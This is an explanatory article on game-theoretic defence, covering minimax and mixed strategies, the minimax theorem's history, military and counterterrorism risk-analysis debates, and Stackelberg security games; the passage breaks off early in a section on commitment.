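# Game-theoretic defence against stronger attackers: minimax strategies and randomisation

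## What can game theory promise a defender against a stronger attacker?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Its oldest and most complete branch deals with two sides whose interests are directly opposed, so it can be applied to security. A defender has more to protect than its guards, money or skill will cover, and an attacker looks for the gap. Often the attacker is also richer, better informed and cleverer, and can work out any fixed plan of protection by watching it for long enough.

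A defender facing a stronger attacker can limit its expected loss by choosing its protections at random, with calculated probabilities. The limit holds even if the attacker knows those probabilities. This result is a theorem of game theory, so a defender who relies on it also relies on its assumptions.

### One guard and two sites

Suppose a defender has two sites and one guard, and an attacker will hit one of the sites. If that site is unguarded, the defender loses $6 million at the first site or $3 million at the second. If it is guarded, the defender loses nothing.

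Game theorists call the two sides players and the result for each a payoff. A pure strategy is one definite plan of action. In *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer from the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, Williams (1954) required only that a strategy be complete and said it "may be utterly bad". Here each player has two pure strategies, so a small table can show the defender's losses.

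| | Attacker hits first site | Attacker hits second site |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at first site | 0 | 3 |
| Guard at second site | 6 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

If the defender always guards the first site, which is the more valuable one, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 3. Hitting the unguarded site is the attacker's best response, the action that does best against a given strategy of the other side. If the defender always guards the second site, the attacker hits the first and the defender loses 6. The best a fixed plan can guarantee is therefore a loss of no more than 3.

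The defender can instead draw lots before each shift, sending the guard to the first site with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. This is a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for choosing among pure strategies. An attacker who hits the first site finds it unguarded one time in three, for an expected loss of 6 × 1/3 = 2. An attacker who hits the second finds it unguarded two times in three, for an expected loss of 3 × 2/3 = 2. Alternating between the sites also gives an expected loss of 2. Drawing lots therefore cuts the defender's worst-case expected loss by a third without adding guards.

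To see where the 2/3 comes from, let p be the probability of guarding the first site. The expected loss from an attack is 6(1 − p) at the first site, which falls as p rises, and 3p at the second, which grows. The attacker will choose the site with the larger expected loss, so the defender wants to make that loss as small as possible. It is smallest when the two losses are equal, at p = 2/3, where each is 2. By comparison, the attacker can get 3 from the first site at p = 1/2 and 2.7 from the second at p = 0.9. The strategy with the smallest worst-case expected loss is called the minimax strategy.

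No strategy can guarantee the defender an expected loss below 2, because the attacker can randomise too. Suppose the attacker strikes the first site with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. If the guard is at the first site, the expected loss is 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the guard is at the second, it is 6 × 1/3 = 2. The attacker can therefore force the same expected loss that the defender can hold it to, and this figure is called the value of the game.

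The attacker mostly goes for the less valuable site because it is usually unguarded. Williams worked a version of the same problem in which one installation is worth three times the other. There the defender should favour the more valuable one by 3 to 1, and the attacker should favour the lesser one by the same odds.

If the two losses are a and b, with a the larger, the guard should be at the first site with probability a/(a + b). The expected loss is then ab/(a + b), against b for the best fixed plan. Randomising therefore halves the loss when the sites are equally valuable, but saves almost nothing when one is worth far more than the other. In another of Williams's examples, two bombers fly together, one of them carries the bomb, and an enemy fighter can attack only one. Always putting the bomb in the better-protected aircraft gives it an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack. Choosing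 the aircraft by lot, at odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the better-protected one, raises the figure to 86⅔ per cent.

### The minimax theorem

In the two-site game the lowest ceiling that the defender can set and the highest loss that the attacker can force turned out to be the same number. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens when both players have finitely many pure strategies. Write aᵢⱼ for the defender's loss when the attacker uses pure strategy i and the defender uses pure strategy j. Let x be the defender's list of probabilities and y the attacker's. The expected loss is then L(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ aᵢⱼ xⱼ, and the minimax theorem is

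max over y [ min over x L(x, y) ] = min over x [ max over y L(x, y) ] = v

where v is the value of the game. On the left the attacker commits to probabilities first and the defender replies; on the right the defender commits first and the attacker replies. Going first can never help, so the left side cannot exceed the right. With pure strategies alone there is often a gap. In the two-site game an attacker who names a fixed target gets 0, and a defender who names a fixed post loses 3. Mixed strategies close that gap at 2.

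Some games have no gap between the results that the two sides can guarantee with their best fixed plans. Such a game has a saddle point, and neither side needs to randomise or keep anything secret. Williams gave the chance of finding a saddle point in a payoff table filled with random numbers as two in three when each side has two strategies, three in ten when each has three, and less than one in a thousand when each has nine. A fixed plan is unlikely to be best when the lists of options are long, although real security problems are not random tables.

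The standard proof also shows how to compute the answer. It uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The first step, in the derivation by von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, is to notice that the attacker's best response can always be a pure strategy. The expected loss from a mixture of attacks is a weighted average of the losses from the separate attacks, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So the defender can ignore the infinitely many mixtures open to the attacker and check each attack on the list once. For the two-site game, with x₁ and x₂ as the probabilities of guarding the first and second site, the problem becomes:

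- minimise v
- subject to 6x₂ ≤ v (a hit on the first site)
- and 3x₁ ≤ v (a hit on the second site)
- with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither probability negative.

Adding one third of the first constraint to two thirds of the second gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ v. Since the probabilities sum to 1, v is at least 2 for every choice of x. The weights 1/3 and 2/3 are also the attacker's best probabilities.

The general proof works the same way. Every linear program has a dual, a second program that finds the weights giving the strongest bound of this kind. In a game, the dual of the defender's problem is the attacker's problem. By the strong duality theorem, their best values are equal when both problems have feasible solutions. In a finite game both always do, because any probabilities are feasible if the defender sets v high enough and the attacker sets the corresponding floor low enough. The defender's lowest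 ceiling therefore equals the attacker's highest floor. Solving the program gives the defender the odds for the guard, the value of the game, and, from the dual, the attacks that a capable opponent would choose.

The theorem covers finite games. If the players choose from a continuum, such as the exact moment of a patrol, it needs further conditions on how the loss varies. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a counterexample in 1957 in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff jumps abruptly along certain lines. Even with randomisation, the maximising player can secure only 1/3, while the minimising player can hold the payoff only to 3/7. Infinite games are also harder to compute. According to *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023), a generally applicable technique for solving them is still only partly developed, decades after the mathematicians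 Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker asked for one. A defender can probably tolerate these limits. Even in a game without a value, the defender can cap the expected loss, at 3/7 in the counterexample, although the attacker cannot guarantee inflicting that much. Most protection problems also become finite once the defender divides the day into shifts and the perimeter into sections.

### From card games to the Air Force

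People drew lots to choose their moves in games of strategy long before anyone had a theorem about doing so. Fillion, in *The surprisingly old origins of modern decision and game theory*, traces the first mixed-strategy solution to 1713, when Pierre Rémond de Montmort published a solution of the card game Le Her and credited it to a colleague named Waldegrave. The French mathematician Émile Borel took up the general problem in the early 1920s but could not prove that every such game has a solution.

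Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. According to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), he gave a talk at Göttingen in December 1926, sent a manuscript to a journal in July 1927 and published it in 1928. He wrote that he had learned of Borel's notes only while reading the proofs, and Kjeldsen finds the dates consistent with that. In 1953 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true initiator of game theory, and that the minimax theorem was a lesser achievement than people supposed because it follows easily from older results on linear inequalities. The theorem does follow from those results, but von Neumann seems not to have seen the connection in 1928, and on Kjeldsen's account he came to it gradually over the next sixteen years.

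The computational side came later. In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was developing linear programming for the US Air Force, explained his ideas to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality, which he suspected was equivalent to his own theorem about games. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) still describe the two as equivalent. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's classic argument for one direction, from games to linear programs, was incomplete, and supplies a correct one. A defender needs the other direction, from linear programs to games, which was never in doubt.

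Much of the early work on military uses of game theory took place at RAND. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, RAND began in December 1945 as a project under contract to the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent in May 1948. Lloyd Shapley, Melvin Dresher and other game theorists worked there, von Neumann was a consultant, and Dantzig joined in 1952. Dantzig's *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (1954) gave an elementary algebraic proof in seventeen pages. RAND also published a book of a million random digits, and Williams put a table of random digits at the back of his primer so that readers could make the random draws his solutions required.

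The enthusiasm did not last, and *Games and Simulations* (Dalkey, 1964), a talk by a RAND analyst to a military audience, gave two reasons. First, games with interesting military content were extremely hard to compute, even with few variables. (There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at a hundred sites, for example.) Second, most wars are not zero-sum. Both sides can lose disastrously in a general nuclear war, and the theory for such games usually called for some form of cooperation between the players, which seemed out of place in a war. Dalkey thought the approach still had a future in tactical encounters, where the zero-sum assumption is more plausible. Guarding sites against an intruder looks much more like those encounters than like a nuclear exchange.

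### What exactly the promise is

A defender who plays the minimax strategy has an expected loss of at most v from any attack on the list. A more intelligent attacker can't raise the expected loss above v, because v already covers the worst attack on the list. Nor can a richer attacker, unless the money buys something the list leaves out. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities. Williams would let the enemy learn both the mixed strategy and the whole record of past play. Dalkey wrote that military analysts had been attracted partly because a player could announce the strategy beforehand without losing any expected gains.

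The ceiling holds even if the game is not zero-sum. An attacker who wants publicity more than damage still has to choose an attack from the list, and none of those attacks gives the defender an average loss above v. The zero-sum assumption is needed for the other half of the theorem, that a capable attacker will push the loss up to v. If the attacker wants something else, the defender may be able to do better than minimax.

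The minimax strategy is not good at exploiting mistakes. In the two-site game, either site yields 2, so a foolish attacker does as well as a brilliant one. If the game has a third site worth only 1, the defender should never guard it. The value of the game stays at 2, and an attacker who strikes the third site gets 1. Some errors therefore lower the attacker's payoff, but the defender has made no effort to provoke them.

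Four conditions hold the promise up, and the two-site game is small enough to show what happens when each fails.

The first is the attack set, the list of attacks the model allows. If a tunnel into the first site bypasses the guard and nobody put it in the table, the loss is 6 whatever the odds. Williams wrote that the usefulness of the analysis depends completely on whether the strategies and the payoff table adequately represent the real conflict.

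The guarantee also depends on accurate loss figures. If a breach of the first site would actually cause a loss of 12, guarding it two thirds of the time leaves an expected loss of 4. The figures must also share a unit, so a defender who could lose money at one site and lives at another has to set an exchange rate between them before calculating. Multiplying every figure by the same positive number leaves the best odds unchanged, so a defender who knows only that one site matters twice as much as the other can still work out that it should be guarded two thirds of the time, but not the ceiling on the expected loss.

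The defender must hide the draw, meaning the actual outcome of the randomisation on a given day, as distinct from the probabilities. An attacker who learns the draw will always hit the unguarded site. The expected loss is then 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, which is worse than the loss of 3 from never moving the guard.

Finally, the model fixes the number of attacks. If the attacker can strike both sites at once, the 2/3 mixture again loses 4 on average, and the defender's best strategy is to always guard the first site, for a certain loss of 3. The ceiling on expected loss applies to each attack separately, so an attacker who comes back ten times can expect to do damage of 20.

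The figure of 2 is also an average. On any given day the defender loses 0, 3 or 6, so the average offers little comfort if a single loss of 6 would be fatal. Mixed strategies still make sense without many repetitions because, as Williams pointed out, the mathematics refers to a single play of the game. Someone who faces one decisive attack from an enemy with excellent spies has even more reason to leave the choice to a device whose result the spies cannot predict. Williams did not think it irresponsible to let a device decide, since the careful thought has already gone into the payoffs and the odds.

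### Which of the attacker's advantages it cancels

Resource asymmetry means that one side has more of something than the other. The minimax strategy handles some kinds of asymmetry better than others.

Game theory protects a defender best against an attacker with superior information. In the two-site game, an attacker who has studied the defender for years and knows the odds precisely gains nothing from that knowledge. The guarantee covers only knowledge of the plan, not knowledge of today's random draw or of a weakness the defender has not noticed.

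A similar distinction applies to skill. The minimax strategy completely neutralises skill at choosing, whether it comes from shrewdness or computing power, because the defender has already assumed a perfect chooser. The strategy does not by itself protect against skill at inventing new methods or getting past a guard who is in the right place, so the defender has to include these abilities in the table. Suppose the attacker can beat the guard one time in four, so that the expected loss from an attack on a guarded site is 1.5 at the first site and 0.75 at the second. The expected losses are now 6 − 4.5p and 0.75 + 2.25p, which are equal at p = 7/9. The defender's expected loss is still capped, even if the attacker knows the odds, but the cap has risen from 2 to 2.5.

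Randomising does not reduce the advantage an attacker gains from making more attacks, as the double strike showed. The defender can solve the new game to find the best possible result, but can bring the value of the game back down only by adding guards, making the sites less valuable or limiting the number of attacks.

Budget is the hardest to classify because its effect depends on what the attacker buys. Money spent on watching the guard's habits or on analysts to pick the target is wasted against a minimax defender, but money spent on a second team, better tools or a search for unlisted ways in changes the game. In the extreme case, the attacker can hit both sites at once and overpower the guard every time. The value of that game is 9, which is everything the defender has, and the defender can't lower it by choosing different odds.

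## Should a defender prepare for the worst attack or the most likely one?

A minimax defender limits the damage from the worst attack on its list and ignores how likely each attack is. Critics object that a defender with little money has to consider likelihood, because money spent against one attack can't be spent against another. Military staffs know this dispute as a choice between planning against an enemy's capabilities (what it can do) and planning against its intentions (what it will probably do). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts who advised the US government on terrorism had the same argument.

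### Capabilities and intentions

In the early 1950s, US military doctrine required commanders to plan around an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. A commander had to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success "in view of the enemy's capabilities of opposing him". Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, compared this rule with von Neumann's theory of games and called the rule conservative. An enemy's capabilities correspond to the attack set, and estimating its intentions amounts to assigning probabilities to the attacks in that set.

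One of Haywood's two cases from the Second World War was the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. In early 1943 the Japanese prepared to send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could sail north of New Britain, in bad weather, or south of it, under clear skies. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had to concentrate his search aircraft on one route. According to *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016), the voyage took three days by either route, a storm would hide the convoy for the first day on the northern route, and searching the wrong route would cost the Allies another day. The lecture notes *MATH486 Game Theory* give the resulting days of bombing.

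| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Allies search north | 2 | 2 |
| Allies search south | 1 | 3 |

The convoy is the defender here. It suffers at most two days of bombing if it sails north and at most three if it sails south. Kenney can count on two days if he searches north but only one if he searches south. Both sides should therefore choose north. The convoy's worst case and Kenney's guaranteed minimum are both two days, so the game has a saddle point, and the Japanese should sail north even if the Allies know their route in advance.

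Both commanders did choose north, and the Allies sank all the troop transports and half of the escorts. The convoy had made its best choice, but the smallest loss that a defender can guarantee may still be ruinous.

The table also shows what Kenney would have risked by acting on a guess about intentions. If he believed that the convoy would sail south with probability q, he could expect 1 + 2q days of bombing from searching south, while searching north would guarantee 2. Searching south therefore has the higher expected value only if q is above one half. Haywood thought this kind of calculation was a good use for game theory, since it shows a commander who wants to depart from doctrine how much he would lose if he were wrong.

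Kenney knew more than the table shows, because radio intercepts had given the Allies the convoy's origin, destination and date, though not its route. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, written some thirty years after Haywood's article, argues that facts revealed long afterwards bear on the core of his analysis. But some intelligence, such as an intercepted destination, removes options from the enemy's list, and a minimax planner can use it without guessing the enemy's intentions or estimating any probabilities.

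In *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, the army officer Cantwell (2003) gave the main argument for planning for an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. Whatever the enemy intends must be something it can do, so a plan that covers all its capabilities also covers its intentions. Haywood's example of failing to plan this way was Pearl Harbor, where US strategy made no allowance for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. Cantwell also gave the main argument against planning for capabilities, which is that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover every possibility and still concentrate overwhelming strength anywhere.

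Cantwell applied the method to the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, in which a German army faced two Russian ones. He paired four German courses of action with six Russian ones and ranked the 24 outcomes from 1, the worst for Germany, to 24, the best. The best fixed plan was to defend along the Vistula River, which guaranteed a score of at least 9. A mixed strategy of attacking in the north one time in thirteen and otherwise defending along the Vistula raised the guarantee to an average of about 9.5.

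The odds of one in thirteen are unreliable because they come from ranks, and an outcome ranked 18 is not necessarily twice as good as one ranked 9. A planner can find a saddle point from the order of the outcomes alone, but the best probabilities depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

In the actual campaign, the Germans attacked in the south, a plan that scores worse than defending along the Vistula against every Russian course of action in Cantwell's table. Some historians he cites attribute its success to the Russians' failure to press their advantage in the north. A commander who reads an enemy correctly can do much better than minimax. But one victory doesn't prove the gamble was wise, and Cantwell calculated that the same plan could have produced the worst of all 24 outcomes.

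Capabilities are also easy to misjudge. Cantwell retells the story of Allied air planners who left the German electrical grid off their target list because they assumed it had as much spare capacity as the American grid, when it had far less.

### An 18-stage tree of expert guesses

Analysts who prefer likelihoods usually use probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for complex technical systems. For terrorism, they usually define risk as the product of threat (the probability that someone attempts the attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attempt succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). An attack with a 10 per cent chance of being tried, a 50 per cent chance of success and a loss of $6 million carries a risk of $300,000. The analyst adds up the risks and recommends the spending that lowers the total most.

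The US Department of Homeland Security used this approach in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, which followed a 2004 presidential directive. The assessment traced each possible attack through a tree of 18 stages. Terrorists chose a biological agent, a target and a means of dispersal, then acquired, produced, stored and transported the material, and the government had chances to stop them along the way. Only the last stage, the consequences of the attack, depended on nature rather than on either side's decisions. For the other stages, experts supplied fixed probabilities for what each side would do, sometimes by converting verbal judgements into numbers (0.2 for "not likely", 0.5 for "likely" and 0.8 for "very likely").

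The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008. In an appendix to the review, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008) called the use of fixed probabilities for an intelligent adversary "an untenable paradigm". Experts can be mistaken, they wrote, but the more fundamental problem is that a terrorist can watch what the defender does and change plans. A probability estimated before the defender spends any money may be wrong once it is spent.

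In the two-site game from the previous section, suppose experts estimate an 80 per cent chance that the attacker will hit the first site, where the defender loses 6 if it is unguarded, and a 20 per cent chance of a hit on the second, where the defender loses 3. Based on that estimate, the guard should always stand at the first site, for an expected loss of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. An attacker who notices this will hit the second site every time, and the loss will be 3, five times the estimate, whereas the minimax strategy would have kept the expected loss to 2.

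A planner who treats the attacker's odds as fixed will nearly always choose a predictable defence, whatever the estimate. If the estimated chance of an attack on the first site is above one third, the planner will always guard that site, and if it is below, always the second. At exactly one third, randomising is expected to do as well as a fixed plan, but no better.

How much this matters depends on whether terrorists watch defences and adapt. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks thought they do, and *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) opens with a quotation from it: "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly." Golany, Kaplan, Marmur and Rothblum (2009) contrast terrorists with nature in their title, *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not*. A defender against nature should spend each dollar where it lowers expected damage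 most, but a defender against a strategic enemy should protect whichever target still has the largest potential loss, because the enemy will attack there next.

### The defend-attack-mitigate model

Brown and colleagues proposed a replacement with three steps. The defender buys a package of protections, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the package has made available, such as a stockpiled vaccine. Let D(d, a) be the expected damage from attack a when the defender has bought package d, and let R(d, a, m) be the amount by which response m reduces it. If x is the attacker's list of probabilities and y the defender's division of effort among responses, the problem is to find

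min over d [ max over x min over y ( Σₐ D(d, a) xₐ − Σₐ Σₘ R(d, a, m) xₐ yₘ ) ]

subject to the budget and to limits on resources such as aircraft and medical staff. The part inside the square brackets is a zero-sum game of the kind that linear programming solves. The defender solves one such game for each package it can afford and buys the package with the lowest value.

In a small example, a defender faces three possible attacks, each of which does damage of 10 if the defender spends nothing. With a budget of 3, the defender can buy one of two packages. The first costs 2 and leaves damage of 10, 5 and 7 from the three attacks. The available responses cut the 10 to 9, so the worst case is 9. The second costs 3 and gives the following figures.

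| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| All effort on response 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| All effort on response 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Half the effort on each | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Putting all the effort into either response leaves a worst case of 7. If a share y of the effort goes to response 1 instead, damage is 6 + y from attack 2 and 7 − y from attack 3. These are equal at y = 1/2, which lowers the worst case to 6.5. The attacker can guarantee 6.5 by choosing attacks 2 and 3 with equal probability, so the defender cannot do better with this package, and the other affordable package is worse.

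Expert probabilities could easily have led to the wrong purchase. If the experts had assigned probabilities of 80 per cent to attack 2 and 10 per cent to each of the other two, the cheaper package would have had an expected damage of 5.6, against 6.1 for the more expensive one with its best response, so it would have looked like the better purchase. But an attacker who saw the purchase would choose attack 1 and cause damage of 9.

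In this model, the defender randomises its response but not its purchase. Brown and colleagues had in mind investments too large for the government to hide from taxpayers, and therefore from terrorists, and a country can't change its vaccine stockpile at random from day to day. Randomising the response helps only because the model assumes that the defender cannot tell exactly which attack has taken place. If it could, it would use response 2 against attack 2 and response 1 against attack 3, and the worst case would fall from 6.5 to 6.

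In the example, budgets of 0, 2, 3 and 5 give worst cases of 10, 9, 6.5 and 3.5, and spending more than 5 brings no further improvement. A curve like this shows officials how much protection the next budget increase would buy, so they can debate whether to fund it. A ranking of pathogens does not show this.

For larger problems, Brown and colleagues describe a procedure in which a computer plays both sides in turn. In their example, it starts with no defence, and the attacker replies with an attack that does damage of 10. The computer then tries a package costing 8, against which the best attack does 5. On the third round it picks the package costing 5, and the best attack does 3.5. By then it has also shown that no defence can reduce the damage below 3.5, so it stops.

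Applying the model to the full bioterrorism tree is much harder. Brown and colleagues wrote that even two stages of all-or-nothing choices were difficult to solve, and that three were beyond the available technology. As a shortcut, they suggested treating every choice after the initial investment as a mixed strategy. The minimax theorem then lets the analyst swap the order of moves and collapse the sequence into one simultaneous game.

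The order of moves sometimes matters in reality, though. A roadblock stops a truck whichever pathogen it carries, so it makes little difference whether the defender decides on the roadblock before or after the attacker chooses the pathogen. But a vaccine works only against the right pathogen, so deciding to use it before the release would be a serious mistake. Ignoring the order of moves in such a case makes the attacker look more dangerous than they are, and the resulting estimate may be too pessimistic to be useful.

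Brown and colleagues still wanted experts to estimate each side's resources and skills, and how quickly various activities would use them up, but to leave the attacker's probabilities to the model. The experts behind the 2006 assessment had apparently already explained their probabilities in those terms. In military language, they would have switched from judging intentions to judging capabilities.

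### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that using traditional probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism is unjustified in general, partly because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do. Multiplying threat by vulnerability then gives the wrong estimate. If ten depots each have a one in ten chance of having a broken lock, an analyst who does not know which locks are broken will put the vulnerability of each depot at 10 per cent. But an attacker who quietly tries all ten doors will find at least one broken lock 65 per cent of the time, and will attack only where a lock is broken.

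Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach and disputed the National Research Council's conclusions in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They thought no single method was likely to be adequate for such a new field. Intelligence agencies gather evidence about terrorists' motives, intentions and capabilities, which is incomplete and uncertain but arguably among the best there is. Ezell and colleagues therefore argued that analysts should look for ways to turn this evidence into usable estimates alongside other models of terrorist behaviour.

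Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that he had not refuted any of their technical points. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

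Brown and Cox are right about estimates made one site at a time. In the depot example, the analyst cannot deduce which lock is broken. But an analyst who considers how the attacker searches can work out the 65 per cent figure, which is a probability. The example is therefore a stronger argument against fixed, separate estimates of threat and vulnerability than against the use of probability.

Later probabilistic work has tried to account for how the defence changes the estimates. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method by Robin Dillon, William Burns, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John that divides the benefit of a security measure into deterring attacks, making attempts easier to detect, and reducing the harm from successful ones. They applied it to protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles. The method partly answers the objection because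 the probability of attack now depends on what the defender does, but somebody still has to estimate the size of that effect.

In adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks introduced in 2009, the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs and derives the attacker's choices from them. For each defence, a computer repeatedly draws a set of aims and beliefs at random and works out which attack would look best to an attacker who held them. The share of draws in which an attack looks best is its estimated probability. The defender then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

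Applying the method to the two-site game shows when the defender should act on a belief about the attacker. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker may be one of two types. One wants to cause as much damage as possible. The other wants publicity and values the second site, a famous landmark, at 6 and the first at 3. Both know the odds of finding a guard at each site.

If the defender is 80 per cent sure that it faces the publicity-seeker, its best plan is to guard the first site slightly more than one third of the time. That is just enough to make the publicity-seeker attack the landmark, where the guard usually is, for an expected loss of about 1. If the attacker is the damage-seeker instead, it will hit the first site, for an expected loss of about 4, twice the minimax figure of 2. The average loss is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, which is below the minimax figure. Unless the defender is more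 than two thirds sure that it faces the publicity-seeker, its best plan is the minimax strategy.

Supporters of adversarial risk analysis often stress that it does not need standard game theory's assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's aims and estimates, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Gil Espinasa and Parra-Arnau compared the two methods in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*. They considered whether a security agency looking for terrorist suspects among visitors to certain websites should add an automatic classifier to its human investigators. In their numerical experiments, adversarial risk analysis was generally more cautious about deploying the classifier and required more computation.

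Common knowledge matters for predicting what the attacker will do, but much less for the minimax ceiling, which does not depend on the attacker's aims. A defender who uses adversarial risk analysis gives up some of the minimax protection for a lower expected loss. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the defender actually knows about the attacker.

### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Minimax can lead to a poor choice when the defender can do little about the worst attack. Suppose a defender can prepare against either of two attacks. Preparation would reduce the loss from the first attack from 100 to 98, and the loss from the second from 30 to zero.

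| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for first attack | 98 | 30 |
| Prepare for second attack | 100 | 0 |

The minimax choice is to prepare for the first attack, because the worst-case loss is then 98 instead of 100. Compared with preparing for the second attack, this reduces the loss by 2 if the first attack comes and increases it by 30 if the second does. It gives the lower expected loss only if the first attack is at least 94 per cent likely.

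A common alternative is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Preparing for the first attack leads to a regret of 30 if the second one comes, while preparing for the second leads to a regret of only 2 if the first one comes, so under this rule the defender should prepare for the second. If the defender can randomise, it should prepare for the second attack 15 times out of 16.

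A weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan the defender would never choose can reverse its choice between the others. If the example had a third plan that cut the loss from the first attack to 60 but raised the loss from the second to 200, nobody using the rule would choose it, since its regret could reach 200. But it would be the best plan in hindsight against the first attack, which would increase the other plans' regret for that attack. The largest regret would then be 38 for preparing for the first attack and 40 for preparing for the second, so among fixed plans the recommendation would switch to preparing for the first. The minimax choice would stay the same.

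The better rule depends on who chooses the attack. If an enemy can carry out the worst attack and wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender should expect that attack, and preparing for a different one saves nothing. If the enemy may lack the means for the worst attack, or may not want to cause that much destruction, preparing for it (minimax) is a form of insurance, and the defender should ask whether the protection is worth the resources it takes. Minimax is hardest to justify when the threat is a storm or an epidemic, since neither is aimed at the defender's weakest point.

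Most governments face both kinds of threat with one budget, and they cannot decide how to divide it using minimax alone, because the value of a game does not include how often attacks come. In the two-site game, a second guard would cut the expected loss per attack from 2 to 0. Suppose that, for the same yearly cost, the defender could prevent a loss of 20 from a flood that has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, saving an expected 1 a year. The guard is the better purchase only if attacks come more often than once every two years, so the defender needs to estimate their frequency.

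The frequency of attacks may depend on the defence. In Zhuang and Bier's model, a defender divides its money between protection against terrorism and protection against natural disasters, and an attacker who sees the result decides how much effort to put into attacking each target. More protection can discourage the attacker by making attacks less rewarding, in which case the money does more good than a simple risk calculation would suggest. But it can also lead the attacker to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, which cancels part of the benefit and makes protection against natural disasters comparatively more attractive. Zhuang and Bier intended the model to give qualitative insight rather than guide specific decisions, since the quantities it needs are often difficult to estimate.

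## How should a defender randomise when the attacker watches first?

A group planning to attack an airport can watch its checkpoints for weeks before deciding where to strike. Researchers who design random patrols therefore usually assume that the defender moves first. The defender sets the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker learns these probabilities before choosing a target. This model, the Stackelberg security game, is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm acts first and its rivals respond. *Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the early American car industry, in which General Motors led and Ford and Chrysler often followed.

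### Targets, guards and payoffs

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out the standard version of the problem. The defender has a list of targets to protect and a smaller number of guards, dogs or checkpoints, which the literature calls resources. The attacker hits one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is guarded and one for each side if it isn't. The paper's example for a single target counts gains as positive and losses as negative.

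| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The two sides' payoffs need not be equal and opposite. Here the attacker gains 30 from a successful attack, but the defender loses only 20. The model does require that guarding a target makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker. It also assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether that target is guarded. If the attacker hits the first terminal of an airport, it makes no difference whether the dogs were at the second or the third.

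Only the target under attack matters, so the defender can describe its whole plan with one coverage probability per target, the chance that a guard is there when the attack comes. With m guards, the coverage probabilities add up to at most m. If the target in the table has coverage c, an attack on it is worth 30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c to the attacker and 5c − 20(1 − c) = 25c − 20 to the defender. The attacker chooses the target where an attack is worth most to it. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) adds a dummy target to represent the attacker's option of staying at home. If staying at home is worth nothing, coverage above 75 per cent deters an attack on the target in the table.

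A defender commits by fixing its mixed strategy in advance and keeping to it whatever the attacker does. The attacker learns the coverage probabilities but not which targets will be covered on a given day. In the usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender chooses the probabilities that give it the best outcome when the attacker plays a best response to them. The definition also needs a rule for ties, usually that an indifferent attacker hits the target that suits the defender best.

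### What commitment is worth

The publicity-seeking attacker from the previous section shows what a defender can gain by committing. This attacker values the first site at 3 and the second, the landmark, at 6. The defender would lose 6 at the first site and 3 at the landmark.

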